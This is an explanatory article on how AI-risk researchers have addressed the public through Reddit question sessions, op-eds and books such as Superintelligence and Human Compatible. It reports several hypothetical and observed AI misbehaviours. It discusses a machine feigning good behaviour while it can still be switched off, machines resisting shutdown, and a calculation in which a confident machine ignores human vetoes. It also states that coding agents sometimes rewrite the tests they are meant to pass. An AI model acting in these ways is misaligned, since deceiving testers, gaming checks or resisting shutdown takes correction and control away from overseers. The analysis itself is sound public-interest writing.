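# How AI Safety Researchers Have Addressed the Public Through Question Sessions, Articles and Books, and What It Has Achieved

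## The claim, the speakers and the three formats

Since about 2014, a small group of researchers has been telling the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They have answered questions on Reddit, written articles for newspapers and magazines, and published books for readers with no technical training. People disagree about whether this outreach has done any good, and some who share the worry think it has made matters worse.

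### The claim

The best-known version of the claim is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence released by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", as preventing pandemics and nuclear war should be. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

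The sentence contains no probability, date, account of how extinction would happen, or remedy. The Center explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that it hoped a short statement would open up discussion. People could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and wanted more research, or expected extinction and wanted AI development stopped. Even one signatory's estimates can vary a good deal. Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50%. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, cites both figures.

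MIRI's position goes much further than the Center's sentence, and a reader can fully agree with that sentence while doubting most of MIRI's argument. MIRI's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". They argue that AI will not level off at human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. They also think governments could still prevent extinction if they acted aggressively enough.

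Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. It did not exist when the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, told an interviewer that most AI systems did specialised jobs such as playing chess or ranking search results. Ten years later MIRI wrote that general systems seemed to be within reach and were unlikely to stay at the human level for long. Part of its argument was that a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and that a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. As a practical example, it cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human.

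Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, the term comes from a 2014 paper that Soares, now MIRI's president, co-wrote. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Without any malice, it might eliminate people so that they could not switch it off, since a switched-off machine makes fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as raw material. He argued that most goals would have similar results in a system capable enough to achieve them fully, and that nobody yet knew how to pick a safe goal and build it in.

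An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future. This includes some outcomes that people would survive, such as machines holding power permanently. A disaster that killed billions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count.

### The speakers

Bostrom is a career academic. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an Oxford professorship from 2008 to 2024 and the directorship of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. He now runs a small research organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He was writing about superintelligence for an academic journal as early as 1998, so his public work came late. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,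 is both an academic and a campaigner, because he also leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs public campaigns on AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares was an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined, according to MIRI. For most of its history, the institute did technical research on how to build very capable AI safely. It began scaling back that work in late 2020 and turned to communications and policy in 2023, because its leaders had concluded that the research was going "far too slowly to prevent disaster", as MIRI wrote in a review of 2024. MIRI now aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and it tells its supporters that no lesser measure will be enough.

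Academic speakers are not necessarily moderate, and the two professors, Russell and Bostrom, differ more on policy than their job titles suggest. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell called it "utterly reckless" to make these systems more capable before anyone understands how to make them safe, and he demanded strict government regulation. Bostrom said in 2014 that asking whether to stop building AI was "somewhat idle" because there was no prospect of stopping.

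### How the formats work

An AMA ("ask me anything") is a public question session in writing, usually on Reddit, a site where users post to thousands of boards and vote on each other's posts. Boston University's *Guide to Reddit AMAs* gives professors instructions for holding one. The guest posts a title, a short biography and proof of identity, typically a photograph of them holding a sign with their username and the date. They then type replies for about two hours. Users ask the questions and vote on them, and by default Reddit shows those with the most votes first.

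So the readers partly set the agenda. The guest can ignore any question, as Boston University tells its professors, and can sort the page by newest first to answer questions that few people voted for. Soares held a session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He collected questions a day in advance and set aside three hours to answer them. His post, *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, invited questions about his personal history as well as the technical problems.

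Reddit's main board for these sessions, r/IAmA, has more than 21 million subscribers according to Boston University, though that figure is a poor guide to how many people follow a given session. The board's guests have included Barack Obama and Bill Gates (Arthritis Research Canada, *Reddit IAMA Guide*, 2018). The university describes the typical audience as "informed, and on the geeky side", so it is not typical of the general public. The sessions may also reach people indirectly through the press, since reporters look for experts on Reddit and professors who held AMAs have told the university that more journalists contacted them afterwards. Unlike an article, an AMA also leaves a written record of what strangers found puzzling or hard to believe.

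An op-ed is a signed opinion article in a newspaper or magazine by someone who is not on its staff. The editor holds most of the power. The New York Times asks for 800 to 1,200 words that have not been published elsewhere, and warns that it has to reject many excellent pieces (*New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*). David Shipley, who once edited the page, said that 1,200 unsolicited articles arrived every week and that most were rejected for lack of room, according to the Public Affairs Council. The Washington Examiner's *Guidelines for submitting an op-ed* (2026) set a shorter ideal of roughly 600 words. At that length, a writer has about 150 words for each step of an argument with four contested steps, like MIRI's, and fewer if they also answer objections.

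The Times also checks facts. Once it accepts an essay, the author must supply a source for each factual assertion, and the paper leaves out any that it cannot confirm. This works well for the date of a law or the number of people without health insurance, but much less well for a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. The checkers can confirm that Hinton gave a figure of 10%, but not whether that figure is accurate.

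An article's author often does not write its headline. A regular op-ed writer reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Op-Ed Headlines in Newspapers* that papers neither ask authors which headline they would prefer nor show them the chosen one. Editors consider factors such as length, house style, search engines and how to catch the reader's eye. Headlines sometimes make claims that the author does not make or even believe, as a journalist complained in the Washington Examiner's *Let's stop arguing with headlines that the writer didn't write* (2014). This matters for AI safety because many people see a headline and never open the article, and a critic who finds a researcher shrill may be quoting a headline the researcher did not write.

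A trade book is a book sold to general readers through ordinary bookshops. Of the three formats, it gives the author by far the most space, usually several hundred pages, and the most control over the argument. The publisher pays the author an advance before any copies are sold and recovers it from the author's share of later sales. This gives the publisher a reason to promote the book, and a publicist tries to place interviews, extracts and reviews well before publication. The New York Times Book Review, for example, asks to see a book at least three months before publication and does not promise to cover it. Reviewers are free to criticize the book, and a review may be all that people who never buy it learn about it.

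Publishers and authors like to cite bestseller lists as proof of success, but a rank on the Times list shows only that a book outsold those below it that week, not how many copies it sold. The Times compiles its lists from sales that shops report each week in confidence. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) reports that the paper keeps the shops' names secret and that authors have tried to game the list for as long as it has existed. Usually, a politician's campaign group, a large church or a hired firm buys enough copies in the right places to push the book onto the list. In 1995, after such a scheme came to light, the Times began printing a small dagger beside titles for which it had detected bulk orders. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi that a place on the list itself brings further sales. A high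 rank is therefore both a sign of a book's reach and partly a cause of it, and neither the rank nor the sales figure shows how many buyers read to the end.

### What "achieved" can mean

The speakers want different things. The Center for AI Safety hoped to open a discussion, Russell wants strict regulation, and MIRI wants a worldwide halt. An effort that the Center could call a triumph might count at MIRI as a failure. It helps to separate five meanings of success, which run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

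1. The message reaches people. They read the article, the answers or the book, or at least hear about it.
2. Beliefs change. Readers come away thinking something they did not think before, and still think it some months later.
3. Influential readers act. A minister, a company founder or a rich donor takes the argument seriously enough to do something about it.
4. People and money move into safety work, by which this field means research and policy aimed at preventing the outcomes described above.
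5. Laws change, or AI companies behave differently.

Evidence of one effect is weak evidence of the next. Reach, for example, does not establish a change in belief. People who buy a book about extinction from AI may already have held its view, and a vote for a question on Reddit shows interest, which a sceptic can have too. Timing also makes it hard to tell what changed people's minds. In a press release issued the same day as its statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The statement could not have persuaded those people, but a survey taken a month later would have found a worried public and tempted somebody to give the statement the credit.

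A change in public belief doesn't necessarily influence anyone with power, because voters can think a danger is real and still care more about prices or hospitals. Outreach can also influence people with power without first changing public belief. One donor or official who reads the right book may matter more than a million people who half-remember a headline, so an effort can succeed without achieving everything on the list in order.

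An influential reader who accepts the argument may still not do what its author hoped. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the sentence about extinction while running companies that were building ever more capable AI. A reader who believes that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful may decide either to avoid building it or to build it before anyone else does.

Money and recruits do not guarantee results either. MIRI had donors and staff for two decades, yet its leaders judged that alignment research, including their own, would not succeed in time. Laws are hard to count as results mainly because it is difficult to tell what caused them. Legislators also respond to accidents, lawsuits, lobbyists and elections, so a famous book may have contributed a great deal or nothing to a bill that passes a year later. Even a law is only a means to the speakers' goal of lowering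 the chance of extinction, which nobody can observe directly.

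## The case for patient explanation: Bostrom, Russell and other academic authors

The claim that AI could lead to human extinction sounds like a film plot to people hearing it for the first time. Bostrom, Russell and a few other academics have tried to overcome this by writing as academics do. They build the argument in steps, admit what they do not know, and write for people willing to spend some hours on it. They do this mainly because readers cannot check the claim directly when no superintelligence exists to inspect, and so have to judge it partly by who is speaking and how that person handles doubt. An author who names a year and gets it wrong may lose them for good. Readers who have followed the reasoning, unlike those who have only seen a frightening headline, can also defend it later to a sceptical friend.

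Admitting uncertainty about timing weakens the case for precautions less than one might expect, because the case never depended on a date. When his publisher asked how long people had, Bostrom answered, "Nobody knows." According to an early essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, nobody was close to agreement on whether runaway machine intelligence would come within a lifetime, but even a 1% chance of it would justify precautions. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opens with a survey of the most cited AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to match a typical person at most professions within the century but thought it very difficult to say when.

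### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Its best-known comparison is with gorillas. In Khatchadourian's (2015) retelling in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, humans and gorillas are both primates, but humans dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction. People never set out to destroy gorillas, but they were cleverer and wanted the land. Readers can follow the comparison without technical knowledge, and it doesn't depend on an evil robot. Bostrom used a version of it to answer people who would just unplug a dangerous AI. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a little off-switch on the back of the neck.

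Bostrom relies on two further claims to argue that a machine would want something harmful, since the comparison does not show this. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review for the journal Futures, sets them out clearly. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses imply that a capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal would probably compete with people for what both need.

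The paperclip example illustrates both claims, but a reader who knows only the example can easily miss the first. Under Bostrom's interview on the publisher's website, one reader objected that maximising paperclips was "not even a remotely intelligent goal", so no superintelligence would have it. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's answer to this objection, but he does not spell it out in the interview. People sympathetic to Bostrom noticed the problem. In *[link] Etzioni*, an online discussion of a sceptic's article, one of them complained that paperclip stories let critics avoid the underlying argument, and concluded that "we're not communicating very well."

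Much of the book deals with what Bostrom calls the control problem, how to make sure that a superintelligence benefits people even though it will be better than they are at getting its way. He looks for the flaw in each of the obvious solutions. A machine told to keep people safe and happy might, as Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong pointed out, "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". An "oracle" that only answers questions is riskier than it looks. Tests would not show that a machine is safe, since one with bad goals would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could still switch it off.

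The faster a machine improves, the less time people would have to correct a mistake. Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is). At first human engineers supply the effort, but beyond a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to the level already reached. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, it cancels out the growing effort and progress is steady. If it rises faster, progress slows.

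Nobody had measured recalcitrance, and the objections Brundage collected mostly concern this fraction. Yoshua Bengio, who years later signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, thought that exponentially growing complexity might limit any intelligence, human or artificial. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster, which casts doubt on the numerator. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills with no single way to improve them all, so he did not expect one project to outpace the rest of the world.

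Brundage thought that Bostrom had left this question unsettled but had still done enough to defeat the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. That modest conclusion suits a book full of caveats. Brundage was less impressed by Bostrom's advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The advice is hard to disagree with, but it gives little guidance on which technologies these are or how anyone would slow them down or speed them up. A persuaded reader who was neither a researcher nor a donor would have finished the book without anything specific to do.

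### A bestseller and a hard read

*Superintelligence* ranked 17th on The New York Times's monthly list of science bestsellers for August 2014. That list is much narrower than the paper's weekly list for all nonfiction. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced the ranking in *Superintelligence featured NYT Science Bestsellers list* (2014) and noted that Malcolm Gladwell and Daniel Kahneman were on the same list. Three weeks earlier, it had reported that the book was in the top 25 for nonfiction e-books, ahead of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which had by then been on sale for almost three years.

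Neither ranking includes sales figures, but sales of other ranked books varied widely that month. Randall Munroe's *What If?* led American hardback nonfiction with 35,486 copies sold in a week, according to Publishers Weekly (2014). Kirch (2014), in *'Wolf in White Van' Drives Ahead*, reported that a book ranked 16th in hardback fiction with 4,171 copies.

*Superintelligence* is usually said to have sold more than 250,000 copies worldwide, in 31 languages. The figure comes from the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study written for the national exercise in which British universities show the effects of their research, and which helps decide their funding. No independent sales count confirms it. If the figure is right, the book sold about 750 copies a week on average from 2014 to the end of 2020, which is remarkable for a work of analytic philosophy. The university also claims that the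 book "reached over 7,000,000 people". That number matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube, so it counts views of a talk, and some people will have watched it twice. As evidence that minds changed, the university offers comments from dozens of members of the public, one of whom wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. The university chose the comments itself, and they don't show how many readers gave up or remained unconvinced.

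The publisher does not seem to have expected a mass audience. Trade data at the bookseller Bulk Bookstore list the 2014 hardback of *Superintelligence* as "Professional and scholarly", and only the 2016 paperback as "General/trade". The Sunday Telegraph called it "A damn hard read", a line that appears among the praise on the page of another bookseller, NHBS. Khatchadourian called the book "a dense meditation", but the German magazine Der Spiegel found that its sober, cool tone made the danger suddenly plausible. The book won Bostrom some famous admirers, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but the philosopher John Searle denied that computers could have the motives that its argument requires.

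Most people learn about a difficult book second hand, which caused problems for the patient approach. Brundage found that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom's ideas "abound in the media". Some op-eds tried to refute Bostrom and his admirers by listing things that AI could not yet do, though Bostrom had never denied these limits. He held that superintelligence might be decades away and that making it safe could take just as long. According to Khatchadourian, the argument took place mostly on blogs and in the popular press, which ran headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it and caricatured both sides.

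Even friendly coverage left out part of Bostrom's argument. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) gives a lively account of the paperclip machine but attributes the danger to an agent that "lacks common sense" and to "bad programming". This suggests that the machine is stupid and that making it cleverer would solve the problem. Bostrom's machine may understand perfectly well what people meant, but it was built to pursue a different goal. Five years later, a critic attacked Russell on this point.

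### *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*

The academics who followed Bostrom wrote more readable books, and Tegmark tried hardest to entertain. He opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story about the Omegas, a team inside a technology company who secretly build an AI that improves itself, makes them rich and eventually lets them take over the world. The book is hopeful in tone and written for readers of popular science. Tegmark said in *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years?*, on the radio programme Science Friday, that everything he loves about civilisation comes from intelligence, so more of it could solve problems that stump people today, or could let them "screw up like never before".

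The story makes the idea vivid by assuming the step that experts dispute most, that one small team outruns everyone else on Earth. Hanson could not see this happening. The story also has the "good-story bias" that Bostrom had warned about. Stories need human heroes, obstacles and time for a plot, but a more likely disaster might be one in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is dead.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that AI has always rested on a "standard model", in which people give a machine an objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. This works while machines are weak, but with a very capable one, any mistake in the objective becomes a disaster, and people can't write down everything they care about. Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which are uncertain what those preferences are.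 Such a machine would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

An example shows why uncertainty has this effect. Suppose a machine is considering a plan and thinks there is a 60% chance that people would value the plan at +10 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −10. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets a person veto the plan, the bad cases count as zero because the person would block them, and the expected value is 6, so the machine expects to do better by deferring.

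Russell (2019) wrote in The New York Times that such machines "will always defer to humans", however intelligent they become. The word "always" is a simplification. If the machine is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99. But if it also believes that people wrongly veto one good plan in twenty, asking is worth only about 9.5, and the machine does better by ignoring them. The machine defers only while it has enough to learn from the person who can switch it off.

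Russell's diagnosis, at least, can be retold accurately. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a former IBM executive, did so on his blog, including the point that a machine needs no consciousness or malice to do harm. He added the old joke that people always use their third wish from a genie to undo the first two. He is hardly a typical reader, but few newspaper accounts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been as accurate. Russell also wrote for sceptical engineers. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of their professional body, printed part of his book as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in which he remarks that it is odd for AI researchers, of all people, to claim now that AI can never surpass humans.

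Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a colleague of Bostrom's, gave AI one section of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about every kind of existential risk, from asteroids to engineered diseases. This breadth keeps him from seeming obsessed with AI and lets readers compare it with other dangers. He puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, higher than any other risk in the book. For a general audience he starts from expert opinion. In the version that the magazine Nautilus printed, he reports that leading AI researchers, surveyed in 2016, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That single date doesn't show how much the answers depended on the question's wording. Other researchers in the same survey, asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, typically gave a date more than a century away.

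On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with Yudkowsky's readers, the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* recommends Ord's pages to anyone who has to introduce the subject. Newspaper readers were less likely to see those pages. The book came out in March 2020, as the coronavirus was closing universities, and The Guardian reprinted its section on pandemics, according to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

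### Disputes in the press

The first of these exchanges began in May 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, when the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article opened with a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. Russell and the physicists wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that a machine that could improve its own design might do so repeatedly. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would simply wait for them, yet that was roughly what the world was doing about AI.

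The headline named only Hawking, who did not work on AI, and of the four authors only Russell did. This made it easy to answer that the people who built these systems were not worried. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted two of the best-known researchers in the field. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, stressed how hard it would be to create human-level AI. Bengio said that his colleagues worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening", which might put off students and investors or lead some disturbed person to attack a researcher.

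The physicists' side has done much better at predicting the pace of progress. They predicted that the achievements of 2014, among which they counted Siri and a computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, would pale beside those of the coming decades, and this happened in less than one decade. Bengio has changed sides, and he and Hinton both stated their concern in public, as Asterisk's *Why Worry?* recounts. But Bengio has said that ChatGPT's abilities changed his mind, so his case is better evidence that events persuade people than that articles do. The article's main question, whether people can control a superintelligence, remains open.

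In 2016 the argument turned to what experts believe. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He had asked the fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 of them replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

| When will superintelligence arrive? | Share of 80 replies |
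|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | 0% |

Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as outside the foreseeable future, so he counted 92.5% of the replies against Bostrom. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked his respondents whether AI posed a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They argued that the same logic would let people ignore climate change. Bostrom's survey had asked about the danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni also complained that the pessimists forget the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell answered that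 an engineer can study meltdowns without forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity.

Dafoe and Russell clearly had the stronger argument, but their figure is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 of the 100 researchers whom Bostrom's team approached had replied, and "bad" covers many outcomes less severe than extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but otherwise held to his view that time would tell.

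The replies were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, but the longer forecast now looks much less safe. Bostrom, who once declined to guess, now writes on his website that the arrival of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists signs that Etzioni later said would show advanced AI was getting close. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models solved the pronoun puzzles years ago, and Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, so the signs Etzioni named have begun to appear.

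Both sides of the quarrel over surveys have credentials, which weakens any appeal to them. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered a list of unworried researchers with a list of worried ones. Larger surveys have not ended the argument. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the ethicist Margaret Mitchell complained that a big survey of researchers had left out the conferences on AI ethics. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as a sign that extinction is not their main worry. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. Lay readers who want to defer to the experts first have to decide which experts to trust and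 which question to ask them.

The 2019 exchange went deeper. In his New York Times article, Russell imagined a climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. He dismissed the idea of switching such a machine off, since it would foresee the attempt as a chess program foresees its opponent's moves. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, replied in the same paper with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), adapted partly from her book for general readers. She disputed the view of intelligence behind Russell's example. Human intelligence is a tightly connected whole, she argued, in which emotions, social sense and even irrational biases may be necessary parts. She argued that a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals along with its understanding,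 within human society, rather than have an objective "inserted" into it, and that its common sense and values would restrain it. She admitted that she could not prove this, and she thought that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries".

Her argument essentially denies the orthogonality thesis, which makes it much stronger than a list of things computers cannot do. Another objection from that autumn is easier to answer. Zador (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. The machines Bostrom and Russell describe would not need one to resist being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task, whatever the task is.

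Mitchell's timetable has aged badly. Single systems now write software, prove new theorems and discuss poetry, all without emotions or sleep. She was partly right about the nature of machine intelligence. Today's models learn most of their abilities, and a good deal of common sense, from human writing. None would misread a request to lower carbon dioxide as Russell's climate system does. She quoted Douglas Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might be unable to add fast, and the first large language models were indeed poor at arithmetic, although later ones got round this by using a calculator. But models with common sense still don't always do what they are asked. Coding agents sometimes rewrite the tests they were supposed to pass, while showing every sign of understanding what the user wanted. This favours Russell on the point that matters most for safety, because it shows that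 a machine can understand an intention and still not act on it.

Russell thought the research behind his remedy could take a decade, and insisted that it had to be finished before AI overtook people in the areas that matter. Seven years later, companies train their models partly on human ratings, which borrows something from his idea, but they have not rebuilt the models around uncertainty about what people want.

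## Question sessions on Reddit: what Bostrom and others were asked and answered

Bostrom held a question session in the autumn of 2014, soon after *Superintelligence* came out in the United States, on r/science, Reddit's large forum for discussing research. In a question session, readers can raise objections themselves and get a reply the same afternoon, whereas an author who replies to a critic in a newspaper is usually answering another expert.

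The chemist Nathan Allen had initiated the forum's question sessions that January, according to Hara, Abbazio and Perkins in *An emerging form of public engagement with science* (2019). Volunteer moderators opened the thread early so that readcould post questions and vote on them before Bostrom arrived at 2 p.m. New York time. They told users to treat him with respect and threatened to withdraw privileges from anyone who was uncivil. When Bostrom's *Science AMA Series* thread was archived, it had drawn 523 comments, and 85% of the votes on it were favourable. By comparison, sessions on the forum in 2016 and 2017 averaged 275 posts.

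The archived copy of Bostrom's session shows six answers from him, about 1% of the comments. The copy leaves out many replies, so he may have written more. In six later sessions that Hara and colleagues examined closely, the hosts wrote between 13% and 45% of the posts and answered about half of the questions.

Reddit gives each comment a score, its votes in favour minus its votes against, which is a rough guide to what the readers liked:

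| Subject of the question | Score of the question | Score of Bostrom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bear imagining a superbear | 172 | 119 |
| Searle's hostile review | 78 | 66 |
| Technological unemployment | 59 | 80 |
| Reasons to doubt work on existential risk | 52 | 49 |
| The likeliest cause of extinction | 40 | 24 |
| Four questions, including whether AI is worth the risk | 25 | 15 |

### Bostrom's answers

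In the most popular question, a reader suggested that a bear writing a book about superbears would imagine them larger and stronger, with bigger claws, and could never conceive of a human being. The reader asked Bostrom why a human's guesses about superintelligence should be any better. Bostrom mostly agreed, saying it was "quite possible and even likely" that people's ideas about superintelligence were very naive. He concluded that nobody should permanently build their present misconceptions into such a machine, and that its designers should leave room for "moral growth".

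Bostrom's answer was candid and turned the objection into a design requirement, but it did not explain why anyone should trust the book's predictions, which was what the reader wanted to know. He could have cited the instrumental convergence thesis, which depends only on almost any goal being easier to achieve with more resources. Nobody has to picture a superintelligence or its methods to apply it. Similarly, a bear that could reason could predict that humans would want the land, even if it could not foresee bulldozers.

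Other readers tried to answer. One objected that a bear cannot imagine a superbear because it cannot reason at all, and that Alexander Graham Bell could not have pictured a smartphone either, even though he was intelligent. The questioner replied that people are clever enough to see that there is a step above them, but not to see over it. Somebody else proposed taking one step at a time, with each improved mind working out the next improvement. Another reader answered that a self-improving machine might take those steps faster than people could understand them, which is one of the main worries in Bostrom's book.

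A reader in Australia asked whether machines would put people out of work permanently this time. Bostrom thought they eventually would, once they could do almost everything more cheaply than people. People would then have to live on income from capital and on transfers such as welfare payments. They would also need a culture that did not look down on idleness, because unemployed people lose self-respect as well as money. He gave no date and did not discuss who would own the machines. This was the only one of his six answers to score higher than the question it answered.

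Readers raised the question of ownership themselves, drawing partly on Marx. One feared that automation would raise long-term unemployment to 10–15% by 2025, which proved far too high for the United States. Another doubted that people could be content without productive work, and wondered whether it might be better to strictly limit the power of computers than to try to keep them benevolent, but suspected that it would be too hard to get everyone to agree. MIRI now demands something close to such a limit.

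John Searle had attacked the book in The New York Review of Books, and a reader quoted the review and asked Bostrom whether it described his position accurately. Bostrom said no. He said Searle seemed to think that he expected superintelligence soon, but he was "fairly agnostic" about the timing. Searle also seemed to hold that computers do not really compute, so a superintelligent one would not really be intelligent. Bostrom replied that, whether or not this was true, such machines "could still be dangerous".

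His short answer separated two questions that people often confuse, whether a machine has a mind and whether it can do harm. A chess program, for example, can win whether or not it wants to. He was less persuasive about Searle's theory of the mind, because he said many philosophers had refuted it but gave none of their arguments.

Readers gave them for him, at much greater length. One compared Searle to a creationist. When somebody new to the subject asked for an explanation, another reader described the Chinese room, Searle's best-known thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of instructions and follows them to turn incoming Chinese messages into sensible Chinese replies. The person understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. The reader called the argument "completely asinine", saying that the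 room as a whole understands Chinese even if the person inside does not, and accused Searle of ignoring good arguments.

Another reader had looked up Searle's original paper and pointed out that Searle had published that same objection himself and replied to it. Searle also thought that a machine could certainly think, since people are machines. Newspapers seldom print this kind of correction. It scored 39 points, however, fewer than the 54 for the unfair account of Searle. The readers had also drifted away from Bostrom's point that the machine could be dangerous either way.

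The head of a student futurism society, who had been to Bostrom's talk at Harvard without getting to ask a question, invited him to be self-critical. Were there any reasons to doubt that existential risk was worth people's time and energy? Bostrom listed four:

- Studying these risks could create information hazards, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads, and so increase the danger on balance.
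- Ethics might not be aggregative. If the value of an outcome is not a sum over everyone affected, including future people, preventing extinction may matter much less.
- If value does add up and the universe contains an infinite amount of it, any finite good leaves the total unchanged, since infinity plus one is still infinity. It would then seem to make no moral difference what anybody does.
- A selfish person might find the risk too low, and too hard to influence, to spend anything on it.

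Few campaigners would give a stranger such a list. Even so, many sceptics would give as their main reason that the risk is low or hard to influence, and he raised that possibility only from the selfish point of view. Of the items on the list, the information hazard has mattered most since. A book that explains how powerful AI could become may also make it look worth building, and critics later made that charge against the warnings themselves. A reader asked Bostrom whether there was "a safe middle road", but no reply from him is visible.

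Another reader asked whether the rewards of AI outweighed the risk. Bostrom answered that this depended on the alternative, and that it would be bad news if somebody discovered that superintelligence was physically impossible. This implies that he valued the chance of a good superintelligence more than he feared a bad one, which may have surprised people who knew him only from headlines about doom. But he had answered an easier question than the reader's. Nobody was about to prove superintelligence impossible, and a person can be glad that it is possible and still want everyone to wait fifty years before building it.

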